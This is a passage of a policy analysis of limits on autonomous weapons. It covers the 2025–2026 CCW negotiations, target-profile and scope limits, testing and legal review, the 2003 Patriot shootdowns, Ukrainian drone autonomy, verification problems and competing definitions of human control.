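The bar on changing mission parameters protects everything else on the list. Suppose that a weapon's software adjusts its target profile during flight in response to what it encounters. The commander judged the attack using the old profile, so her judgement no longer applies to what the weapon will do. Moyes anticipates that manufacturers might argue that the legal review already approved the software's ability to adjust profiles, so a new profile is not a new weapon. He thinks that accepting this argument would defeat the purpose of the review, because reviewers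 need to know what counts as a target. He does not object to people loading a different approved profile between missions.

It is harder to say how much change is too much. The December text barred a system from modifying its parameters "significantly" without a person, but many small adjustments could together change a profile substantially, even if none was significant on its own.

According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026, Türkiye's delegate gave an interpretation of the provision before the Group adopted the final elements. Türkiye understood it to allow autonomous functions within parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Navigation raises little concern, since a weapon has to steer around obstacles to be useful. Self-protection is more troubling if it includes the use of force, because the targets of a weapon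 permitted to attack both radars and anything that threatens it would depend partly on how other people behave.

### Military objectives by nature

Even a perfect sensor can lead to an unlawful strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army uses to transport soldiers and then returns to purely civilian service. If an autonomous weapon strikes the bus after that, it hits a protected civilian object, even though the bus looks the same as when the crew chose it as a target.

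The weapon may have recognised exactly the right bus, but the bus's use had changed, and a camera or heat sensor may not detect that. This error is separate from the sensor performance that p measures in the worked example. Better recognition software therefore doesn't remove the risk, although a shorter search reduces it.

The ICRC proposes limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks. In its working paper, it argues that the risk of striking something that has become civilian is "significantly lower" for these objects than for those that are military only by purpose, use or location. It asked the Group to add a short provision to this effect to the measures on human control.

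The restriction solves one problem but not others. A tank profile can still match a tractor, and people may be standing beside a real tank. An armoured ambulance, which the law protects, may have the same hull as a troop carrier and much the same heat pattern. A tank's crew may be trying to surrender. For these reasons, the ICRC wants the restriction only as one limit among several.

At present the restriction would change little for armed forces, since they already keep mostly to such targets. But a government that is paying to develop wider uses would lose part of what it hopes to gain.

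### What tight limits cost an army

According to Moyes, armed forces see several advantages in autonomous weapons, which can hit objects whose exact location is unknown, strike things as they enter an area, act faster than people, and keep up a threat over time. Limiting these weapons to a small area and a short search means giving up much of this.

In the invented example, four tanks entered the wide area during the search. If tanks are spread as evenly as lorries, the narrow scope contains on average only a tenth of a tank, because the commander has cut the expected number of both by a factor of forty. One match in four is still wrong, so the weapon fires far less often but is no more discriminating.

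If scouts expect the four tanks at a certain ford around midnight, the commander can confine the weapon to a small area there for half an hour and miss few of them, while most of the lorries are elsewhere. Tight limits therefore make an army with poor intelligence miss more targets than one with good intelligence. But a commander who knows that the tanks will be at the ford at midnight can often have a person pick them out one by one. She needs the autonomous weapon mainly if jamming would cut the link to a human operator, or if the targets move too fast for one.

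A narrow target profile will miss some real targets and, as Moyes notes, may suit only a few situations. The restriction to objectives by nature would also exclude a civilian lorry full of ammunition, a house in use as a command post, and many bridges. An enemy could move its troops in requisitioned buses to escape autonomous attack, though a person could still decide to strike those buses with another weapon.

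Russia made a broader objection at the September preparatory meeting, where its delegate claimed that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could significantly reduce the harmful effects of their use, according to the United Nations transcript. He offered no figures. Britain argued more specifically in 2019 that new technology could provide more precise weapons with smaller explosions for fighting in cities. A strict limit could harm the civilians it is meant to protect if an army that cannot use a precise autonomous munition shells the whole street instead. The limit would not harm civilians if the army instead held fire or sent a piloted drone. Moyes adds that an apparently safer weapon may encourage armies to attack more often, so total harm can rise even if each strike does less.

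These drawbacks affect the diplomacy. *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, suggests that some states may prefer to keep the discussion in the CCW, where they can block a new protocol, partly so they can continue using weapons that strict rules might cover.

### From the December text to the September elements

Diplomats had discussed the same limits for years. A chair's draft from June 2019 proposed constraints on tasks, target profiles, time and movement, with the caveat that they "would not alone be sufficient" to ensure compliance with IHL. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), under the report the Group adopted that year, states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

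The December 2025 text went further. Under it, states "should" explicitly limit the number of engagements, and should also keep each weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict its use to "military objects". These were among the measures listed for ensuring human judgement and control. The limits on target types, area, duration and number were meant to let the people responsible adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects.

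By July 2026 the draft no longer included the restriction to military objects. The ICRC protested that this removal, together with the lack of a ban on targeting people, significantly undermined the text. It described the lost provision as a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the December wording did not clearly go that far. Under that wording, a government could have argued that a requisitioned bus full of soldiers was a military object while they were in it. The ICRC's proposed sentence would have ruled out that argument.

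On 3 September, the day before the Group adopted its report, in den Bosch presented a revised draft and listed the main changes, which did not include restoring the restriction. According to the United Nations transcript, he described one of the measures on control as essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. The transcript's paragraph numbers are too unreliable to identify the measure, but his description fits the limits on target, duration and area. If he meant those limits, the Group went back to language that states had already accepted. The limit on the number of engagements would then be the most at risk, because Digital Watch's summary of the 2023 report does not list it separately.

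The bar on changing mission parameters stayed in the text, since Türkiye's statement the next evening referred to it by number. In den Bosch had adopted "material" throughout the text to define which changes count, because he found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, though lawyers will probably dispute the meaning of "material" too. The off switch and self-neutralisation also seem to have stayed, since the ICRC did not list them among the provisions missing from the July draft and in den Bosch did not mention removing them.

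In den Bosch deleted a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. Its December version asked states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that already exist, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, more depends on the people who use a weapon, and they cannot add an off switch that its manufacturer left out.

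The December text set no maximum area, duration or number of strikes, and in den Bosch announced none in September. Moyes would probably approve, since one figure could hardly suit both a naval gun and a loitering munition. But an army that searches 20 square kilometres for two hours and one that searches two square kilometres for half an hour have both limited their weapons by area and duration. If the sensor and traffic are the same, the first army exposes forty times as many civilian vehicles to a possible mistake.

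## Whether the limits can be tested by users and checked by other states

The commander in the worked example set the boundary and time limit herself, but she had to rely on someone else's tests for the munition's error rate. The opposing government knows even less. When a drone hits a lorry, that government cannot tell whether a pilot chose the lorry, a machine misidentified it as a tank inside a well-drawn boundary, or nobody set a boundary.

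The phrase "technically tractable" conflates these two problems. A commander wants to know whether her own weapon will stay within its limits, and her army can test it for as long as time and money allow. Her enemy wants to know whether she set any limits and kept to them, but he can rarely examine the weapon before it explodes. Better engineering therefore makes the army's testing much easier but hardly helps the enemy check compliance.

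### What a test can establish

An army usually tests in stages. Engineers run the recognition software on recorded sensor data, then in simulated battles, then on a range with real vehicles. Finally, soldiers try the whole weapon in conditions meant to resemble war. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for the US military's developmental testers, adds methods for autonomous systems. In adversarial testing, testers try to make the system fail, and in continuous testing, they keep testing as the software changes. Another method, runtime assurance, usually means adding a second, much simpler program that monitors the main one during a mission and stops it when it is about to break a limit.

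With a monitor like this, users can fairly easily test limits on area, duration and number of engagements. A few lines of code can compare the munition's position with a boundary, its clock with a deadline and its count of strikes with a cap, and engineers can test those lines almost exhaustively. A careful designer would also make the munition stop searching when jamming puts its position in doubt. Limits on the type of target are much harder to test, because no simple program can check whether a hot shape on the road is a tank. A monitor for that would be a second recogniser, with errors of its own.

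Suppose testers drive civilian lorries past the sensor and count the wrong matches. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, testers need 299 error-free trials. For 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Running that many trials is easy with recorded images but hard with real lorries on a range at night.

Independent trials are also harder to arrange than large numbers of lorries. The munition described earlier fails on one night in a hundred, when unusual weather makes every lorry match. Testers would learn almost nothing about this fault from three hundred lorries on one clear night, because they would have sampled only one night's weather. Even if they tested on thirty randomly chosen nights, they would have about a 74% chance of missing the unusual weather.

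### Conditions unlike the training data

Many recognisers learn from labelled examples. An algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers until the software separates pictures labelled "tank" from the rest. This process will use any feature that helps separate them, including some that have nothing to do with tanks. If most of the tanks in the examples stood on bare summer ground, the software may match partly on the colour of the ground. Snow hides that colour, but the software still produces an answer, often with a high confidence score, because it normally has to choose among the categories it was given, and none of them is for unfamiliar objects.

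Small changes in images can make recognition software less accurate. Benjamin Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), collected new photographs for a standard recognition test, following the original procedure as closely as possible. The models they tried lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs. Better models tended to lose less, and recognition software has improved a lot since then, but nobody in that experiment was trying to fool the software. Soldiers hang nets, cages and branches on their vehicles, and they change their habits when they learn what gets them killed.

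The makers of Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertise an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this equals between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of footage at ordinary cinema or computer frame rates, and they question whether that is enough for a weapon that will probably kill the people inside its targets. The comparison is a little harsh because, as they concede, developers probably choose still images with care, and an algorithm learns more from 800,000 varied pictures than from nine hours of one film. But a buyer needs to know how many of the frames show snow, smoke or a tractor, and she can't learn that from the total.

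Delegates in Geneva faced the same problem in September 2026 when they debated whether tests should include "realistic" simulations. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said he had adjusted the wording over time so that no battleground would become a testing ground. Ireland's delegate answered that purely virtual simulations would not be enough. The ICRC suggested simulations that represent the expected operational environment as far as feasible. In the afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript of that session, Ukraine's delegate wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while Britain's wanted to require them only "when necessary".

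The best data on how target-recognition software behaves in a war come from that war, but an army that collects them by letting an unproven weapon choose targets is experimenting on anyone nearby. It can reduce the problem by running the software on live sensor feeds with no weapon attached and comparing its choices with those of human analysts. This measures recognition quite well, but it cannot show how the enemy will adapt once the weapon starts killing people.

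### Legal review, and software that changes after it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers typically do this with the help of engineers and test results. The words "some or all" are useful for autonomous weapons because the lawyers can approve a munition for open desert and reject it for towns. Their conditions then become part of the weapon's defined scope.

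Neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party to the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Ukraine's delegate told the Group that some states outside the protocol have developed effective procedures, while some parties have none. Membership therefore does not reliably show which states review their weapons.

The duty applies to new weapons, and with software it is hard to say what counts as new. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, states should also review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because it invited permissive readings. New Zealand's delegate said a later version, which used "substantial", was circular because a state may have to review a change to find out whether its impact is large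 enough to require a review.

The United States proposed a legal threshold instead. States would review a weapon again after any change that could make it unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter the circumstances in which its use is lawful. This points reviewers to the question that matters, but it doesn't avoid New Zealand's circularity problem, since only someone who has examined the change knows whether it could do either. A simple solution is to run a short standard set of tests after every update and send any surprising result to the lawyers. Testing takes time and resources, and some armies will be tempted to skip it during a war.

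The difficulty is much worse with a weapon that learns during its mission. Once the weapon has altered its own recognition rules, the error rate measured on the range applies only to the old software, and nobody can run 299 new trials over enemy territory. For this reason, Lundgren and Wood consider such weapons already unlawful to deploy. An army can still benefit from learning if it freezes the software before launch, collects data from missions, retrains the recogniser at home and tests the new version before loading it. This delays each update while the enemy is already changing its camouflage.

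### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify incoming missiles and fire at them largely by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars. The criteria in Patriot's software covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

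Several other safeguards failed on the same night. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was not working. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew had an incomplete picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

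On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. This time the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It described the operating procedure as largely automatic and found that operators had been taught to trust the software. It also noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many earlier exercises and that nobody had produced a robust fix.

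According to the task force, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If each flight had passed one battery once, two wrongful engagements would mean an error rate of about one in 20,000 encounters. At that rate, a trial with 300 friendly aircraft would have had a more than 98% chance of showing no error. Many flights never came near a battery, so the true rate per encounter was higher, but testers could still easily have missed the problem.

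Patriot had a crew, a long history and a wealthy owner with strong reasons to avoid shooting at its own side. Testing can still help, since a test using the Tornado's flight path would probably have exposed how broad the system's criteria for identifying missiles were. But the testers would have had to ask what else fit those criteria, and a good record against missiles would not have shown the answer.

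### Drones that finish an attack without their pilot

The war in Ukraine has produced a narrower kind of autonomy. A pilot flies a small explosive drone by watching video from its camera. As the drone drops towards its target, hills, buildings or enemy jamming may block the radio signal. Ukrainian firms therefore sell modules for what they call "last mile" autonomy. In a typical design, the pilot marks a vehicle on her screen, and a processor on the drone tracks that part of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it even if the link fails.

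Wood and colleagues distinguish this fallback from weapons such as anti-radar missiles, which select the final target themselves within settings people have chosen. Software that follows a marked vehicle doesn't need to recognize tanks. It can fail when smoke hides the vehicle or when the lock shifts to another vehicle beside it. Even a perfect record at this task would be little evidence that a drone can search a valley and pick out the tanks by itself.

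TAF Drones, a Ukrainian manufacturer, claims that its module allows "precise targeting" after the link is lost, under electronic attack and against moving vehicles. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian firm, has a similar product. These are sales claims, and the firms' customers cannot easily check them during a war.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60–80% of Ukrainian piloted explosive drones failed to reach their targets. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington put the success rate lower, at 10–20%, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), and estimated that autonomous guidance raises it to about 70–80%.

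The improvement could be less than twofold or as much as eightfold, depending on which baseline is right. Neither estimate comes from a trial in which independent testers fixed the conditions in advance and counted every launch. Units may also give the better drones to their better pilots or use them against easier targets. It seems safe to say that the modules exist, that the basic design is sound and that jamming gives armies a strong reason to buy them, but their exact hit rate is much less certain.

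The hit rate is also the wrong measure for limits on autonomous weapons, because it doesn't show what happens when they miss. If a module succeeds 75% of the time, a commander still doesn't know whether the other 25% of drones crashed in a field or hit the next car. The pilot often doesn't know either, because she loses the video feed when the drone takes over. To find out, somebody would need to watch each strike with a second drone and record the failures as carefully as the successes shown in promotional videos.

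### What the four assurance terms would require

The draft that delegations debated in August and September 2026 included four properties meant to give users the knowledge that a commander lacks in such cases: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The December text had not contained these terms. Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest account in the United Nations transcript of why they belonged together. The delegate argued that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if they can predict its behaviour, and can rely on that judgement only if the weapon behaves consistently. After an incident, the delegate said, investigators need a trace and an explanation to establish who was responsible.

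Predictability would require a developer to tell the commander how the weapon will behave in particular conditions, and the limits of that knowledge. For the heat-seeking munition, this means a list of civilian vehicles that match the profile, with results for rain, snow and fire, and a warning about untested conditions. Türkiye's delegate objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for learning systems and perhaps for any complex system. France, Australia and others wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", which would allow probabilistic predictions. That seems reasonable, though someone would then have to decide how much predictability is adequate for a weapon over a desert and for one near a town.

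A weapon is reliable if it does the same thing each time. A developer would have to report how often the sensor, software, fuse and self-neutralising mechanism fail, and how many trials each figure is based on. Reliability alone does not protect civilians, since a munition that consistently attacks tractors would still count as reliable.

The meaning of traceability caused more confusion. In den Bosch connected it with the difficulty of finding an accountable person after an autonomous attack. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain's delegate replied that in technical use the word means the ability to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. To make that possible, a developer would need to keep every version of the software and training data, and the weapon would need to log its sensor readings and the settings in force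 when it fired. Investigators would still need the army's records to learn who had approved the mission.

A mine's explosion is easy to explain, since "something heavier than 150 kg pressed on it" is a complete explanation. A learned recogniser's matches can't be explained so simply. Developers can highlight the parts of an image that most affected a match, but these methods only approximate what happens inside the software, and a convincing picture may be misleading. France's delegate thought total explainability might not always be possible or necessary. India's was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about the other two terms, because nobody really knew what they would entail for weapon design.

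Russia's delegate wanted definitions before he would agree to any such list, and the American delegate argued that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. The American delegate has a point about the wording of the law, but an indirect requirement seems unavoidable, because it is hard to see how a commander could verify targets or weigh civilian harm with a weapon whose behaviour she does not understand. The American proposal itself kept a reference to reliability tests.

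After these and other objections, the Group dropped all four terms from its final report, as Human Rights Watch points out. It also removed the references to design and development. Armies can still require the same properties in their contracts. A 2026 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which UNODA lists among the Group's side events, examines procurement because that is when states specify how people will interact with a system and carry out legal reviews and assurance. Armies need to set these requirements early because they cannot recover logs from a weapon that was not built to keep them.

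### What an inspector could see

Inspectors can count missile silos or test a sample for nerve agent. They have much less to examine on a drone, because its supervised and autonomous modes may differ only by a setting, or by a file that a crew can load in minutes. An inspector who finds the supervised version therefore cannot be certain that the drone will still be running it the next day.

An inspector would have to examine the software and then confirm that the weapons run the same copy. Governments have good reason to refuse, since this access would also show an enemy how to fool the target-recognition software. Türkiye said on 4 September that nothing in the Group's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Even full access might not satisfy a suspicious rival, because nobody can read trained target-recognition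 software line by line and list what it will attack.

Under In den Bosch's capability test for paragraph 25, an inspector has to prove only what a system could do, not which mode its crew used. But the test raises the question of whether a piloted drone counts as capable of autonomous attack if it would first need a software update. If it does, the rules cover almost every armed drone with a camera and a decent processor. If it counts only once a crew loads the update, a government can keep its whole fleet outside the rules by storing the file on a server until war begins.

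### Proposals, and a state that wants to cheat

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way round the problem of access. They wanted a human operator to control each engagement, and states to keep tamper-evident records to prove it. Each record would include the sensor data the operator saw and the commands she gave. The state would keep the record secret but give an international organisation its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but changing even one frame of video would produce a different hash. After a suspicious strike, the organisation could ask for the record and use the hash to check that nobody had altered it.

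Before each mission, the crew of a weapon with a defined scope could deposit a hash of the target profile, boundary, search time, strike limit and software version. A government accused of an unlimited attack could then show that it had set limits beforehand, without having to publish them during the operation.

Random audits of such records could detect even fairly rare violations. If 5% of the recorded engagements broke the rules, an audit of 60 chosen at random would find at least one violation about 95% of the time. However, a government that wants to cheat will not deposit records of its violations. The organisation has no independent list of strikes, so it cannot notice a missing record unless somebody else reports the strike. A government could also fake a record from the start by having an operator press a button after the machine has already chosen the target. The hash would not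 expose this, because it shows only whether the record was changed later.

The scheme also has a practical gap, because a drone that continues after losing its radio link cannot send back a record of its last seconds and usually destroys any recorder on impact. The data sent before the link failed would still show whether a pilot had marked a target, but not whether the drone hit that vehicle or the one beside it.

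Investigation after an incident can fill some of these gaps, but most of the September debate concerned investigations by the state that used the weapon. The draft required effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting possible violations. Pakistan's delegate stressed that the word "internal" left the choice of institution and procedure to each state. Russia's delegate still wanted the paragraph deleted as interference in domestic affairs. An honest army would learn from such investigations, as Britain and the United States did after the Patriot shootings, but an army that was cheating would use them to blame a faulty sensor.

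Weapons usually land on territory the attacker doesn't control, so the state under attack can collect wreckage, film the site and record radio signals. A surviving processor may show that a drone could recognise vehicles by itself, and many strikes during total jamming would suggest that it did. This evidence is useful but seldom conclusive, because the same wreckage could come from a drone whose pilot had marked the target a minute earlier. The attacker can also encrypt the drone's memory or design it to erase itself.

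Transparency requires less of governments. The December draft encouraged states to exchange legal-review practices voluntarily, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. Britain's delegate particularly valued this as a way to build international confidence in review standards. Such exchanges could help an army that has never reviewed a recognition system built with machine learning. But they do very little against deliberate cheating, since a government can publish an excellent procedure and ignore it.

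Export controls do not depend on a buyer's honesty. A government that makes advanced sensors or autonomous targeting software can refuse to sell them, or license them only with hardware that enforces a time limit. This may slow states and armed groups that have no industry of their own. It does not stop a violator that builds its own weapons, and it works poorly for ordinary cameras and processors, or for software that people can copy. An observer organisation reminded the Group in September that technology companies, data providers and research institutions all contribute to these weapons. Export officials therefore have many more transfers to watch than sales of finished missiles.

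### How far a treaty can go without inspectors

Supporters of a treaty reply that states have made useful weapons rules with little or no verification. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war. IHL largely works this way too. Nobody inspects an artillery brigade to confirm that its officers weigh civilian harm, but few people conclude that the rule of proportionality is worthless. Military lawyers can insist on a written limit inside their own army, and other governments can cite it after a suspicious strike.

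The 1972 convention against biological weapons is a less encouraging precedent. It has no inspection system either, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it. Rules without inspectors work best if breaking them brings little military benefit or is easy to detect. Letting drones choose their own targets could bring a large benefit when their radio links are jammed, and outsiders may be unable to tell that the drones are doing so.

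But some limits are easier to check than others. Ireland's delegate pointed out that the CCW's amended protocol on mines already contains technical specifications that go beyond general IHL. For certain anti-personnel mines, no more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Anyone who obtains a batch can test whether it meets these limits. A treaty could set similar standards for the timers and self-neutralising mechanisms of autonomous weapons, preferably in hardware that a software update cannot override.

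Armies will keep to some of the remaining limits out of self-interest. To avoid hitting its own tanks and aircraft, an army wants its weapons to have a narrow target profile and stay inside their set boundary, whether or not anybody inspects them. It has less reason to protect the other side's civilians, and a government under attack may doubt that its enemy is trying to. Each side would mostly have to judge from the pattern of the other's strikes whether it was observing the limits that protect civilians.

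## What human judgement and control requires

An army can test only some of its weapons' limits, and outsiders can check even fewer, so diplomats have spent much of their time discussing the people who use the weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of a session in the Group's last week, delegates from Panama and Canada called the paragraphs on human control the heart of the discussion. Nearly every government in the room accepted that people must keep some control over autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about what a person has to do to keep it.

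A person might control a weapon by approving each strike beforehand, by supervising the weapon with the power to stop it, or by setting its scope in advance, launching it and answering for the result. Paragraph 25 doesn't cover weapons that need a person's approval for every strike, so the negotiations were mostly about supervision and advance limits.

### A ship under attack and a six-hour search

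Suppose a ship's radar picks up an incoming missile 14 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second. The crew has 20 seconds before it hits. A sailor who needs eight seconds to study the track, rule out an airliner and press a button can do this twice in that time. If six missiles arrive together, she needs 48 seconds, so the ship would probably be lost if she had to approve each shot. Letting the gun fire without her approval while she supervises helps only a little, because it may well have fired before she realises it has selected the wrong track. Singapore's delegate used air defence as an example for this reason, and doubted that a person could intervene meaningfully in so little time.

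The ship's officers can still decide when to switch the gun to automatic, where it may fire, and which speeds and heights count as a threat. These decisions give them real control because they can see on radar what is flying nearby and can switch the gun off when the attack ends.

Suppose a commander sends a munition to hunt for tanks behind enemy lines for six hours, in an area where jamming will cut its radio link. She studies that morning's images, finds no civilians and records her conclusion that the strikes will be lawful. In the fourth hour, families fleeing a shelled town drive into the area. She may see them on another drone's video, but she cannot call the munition back. Like the ship's officers, she set the scope in advance and accepted responsibility, but her judgement no longer affects what the weapon does.

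One of the chair's drafts from that week would arguably have accepted this. It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack will comply with IHL. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate objected that a state could make this determination in good faith and satisfy the paragraph even if it could not constrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. Norway's delegate added that a determination before activation is sometimes but not always enough, because Additional Protocol I requires constant care and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change.

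Ireland proposed that people must remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore's delegate thought this implied constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the proposal required only that somebody be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law calls for one.

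Norway's reading is more convincing. It does not require the ship's crew to make a new legal assessment in twenty seconds, which they could hardly do. It would probably rule out the six-hour search, unless the commander found a much emptier area or a way to keep the link. Some armies will find that too restrictive, since jamming is a large part of why they want the weapon.

Existing law leaves room for argument here. If it "becomes apparent" that a target is not a military objective, Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to call off the attack or suspend it. A crew with no video link can learn very little about the target during an attack, so this duty, read alone, would be easier to meet for an army that knew less. Norway therefore relied on the broader duty of constant care.

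### Four phrases for the human role

| Phrase | Who uses it | What it commits a state to |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Campaigners and many states | Control that is good enough to make a difference to the attack |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The US Department of Defense | Weapons that let people exercise as much judgement as the department considers appropriate |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The draft of December 2025 | Both judgement and control by people, in an amount that varies with the situation |
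| Control and human judgement | The elements of September 2026 | Judgement by people, and control whose form governments still dispute |

Article 36, a British non-profit, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. Two American defence analysts, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, set out three requirements for it in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015): people must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful; and testing and training must make their control effective. The commander of the six-hour search made a conscious decision to use the weapon, but she could not know enough about conditions in the fourth hour to judge whether an attack then would be lawful.

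Some military researchers find the phrase too restrictive. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer to extend "mission command", in which commanders in many Western armies give subordinates an aim, limits and an acceptable level of risk, then let them decide how to proceed. This describes fairly well how a commander would use a capable machine. But mission command relies on mutual trust and shared understanding, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. A human lieutenant who sees families on the road understands without being told that the plan has changed, and he can be court-martialled if he fires anyway.

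The Group moved away from "meaningful" towards "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Belgium's delegate said that even "human judgement and control" was a compromise for the many delegations that had started from the stronger phrase. The United States disliked the compromise too. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter on the negotiations by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, American diplomats argued in 2025 that the term was new, that IHL did not require it and that states understood it differently. They wanted the Group to set out existing legal duties and practical measures instead. They were right that the term is vague, since a general can always claim that the context called for very little control. But the word "appropriate" in the American policy has the same weakness, and a US government paper of 2018 called it "a flexible term".

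In the last week of the talks, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest ongoing human control over a weapon in operation. Britain's delegate argued that people are only one part of an army's wider set of controls. Pakistan's delegate replied that people draw the boundary, set the duration and choose the target profile, so "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) also recommended applying "human" to both nouns.

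The new order seems to have survived, since both Türkiye's statement on the last evening and in den Bosch's summary the following week used it. It will change little for most weapons. For example, a timer that ends a search after twenty minutes is a control, and a person chose that limit under either wording. The order matters more if a government counts the weapon's own checks as control. Finland's delegate came close to this when she observed that onboard intelligence can abort an attack at any point in the authorised operation. Such a feature could save lives, but it depends on the same sensors that may have misidentified the target.

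### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They may exercise this judgement when they decide how, where and why to use a weapon, and then let it select targets alone. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, though people often describe it in one of these ways.

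The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023, and the revised version was still current policy in late March 2026. For some weapons, it adds a special review by senior officials. A drone that hunts for tanks across a valley without supervision, for example, would need approval twice. Before formal development starts, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before any unit receives it, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

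These officials need evidence that the drone works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator. If its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, testers must examine it again.

The directive exempts many weapons from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend a crewed ship or base against missiles. It does not apply to mines at all. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", even for the valley drone.

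Congress requires the Pentagon to report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and to notify legislators of waivers and changes to the directive. This gives legislators a chance to object, but the directive remains an internal policy that a later administration can rewrite. The directive also sets no minimum level of human judgement that another government could hold the United States to.

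### How governments read the agreed words

On the evening of 4 September, before the Group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate put on record an interpretation of the references to control and human judgement. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood them to create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not to require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

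Russia's delegate went further at the preparatory meeting the following week. He wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" of human control to each state, according to the United Nations transcript. A government that used the six-hour munition could then claim that its commander's signature was its chosen form of control, and other governments would have no agreed standard for challenging that claim.

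The ICRC takes the meaning of "human judgement and control" from the practical measures listed with it, such as a responsible chain of command, a limited scope and a way to deactivate the weapon. On this view, a commander's approval is not enough, because the scope must also be narrow enough for her to foresee the effects, and she must have some way to end the attack.

The ICRC and Türkiye agree on more than this contrast suggests. The ICRC's view is that IHL has long required control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but the ICRC's delegate told the Group that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The dispute is over whether an army must apply every measure each time. The ICRC considers all the measures a minimum, though their details vary. Australia's delegate could not accept measures that applied in all circumstances, and Israel's wanted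 to describe them as measures that control "can include, where appropriate".

The US delegate gave a more detailed position. In the United Nations transcript, he listed what the law always requires in an attack: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit harm to civilians. He would have required intervention during an attack only "to the extent feasible". On one point he wanted firmer language than the draft, which asked only that people "can" limit a weapon's effects. He argued that they need to actually limit them.

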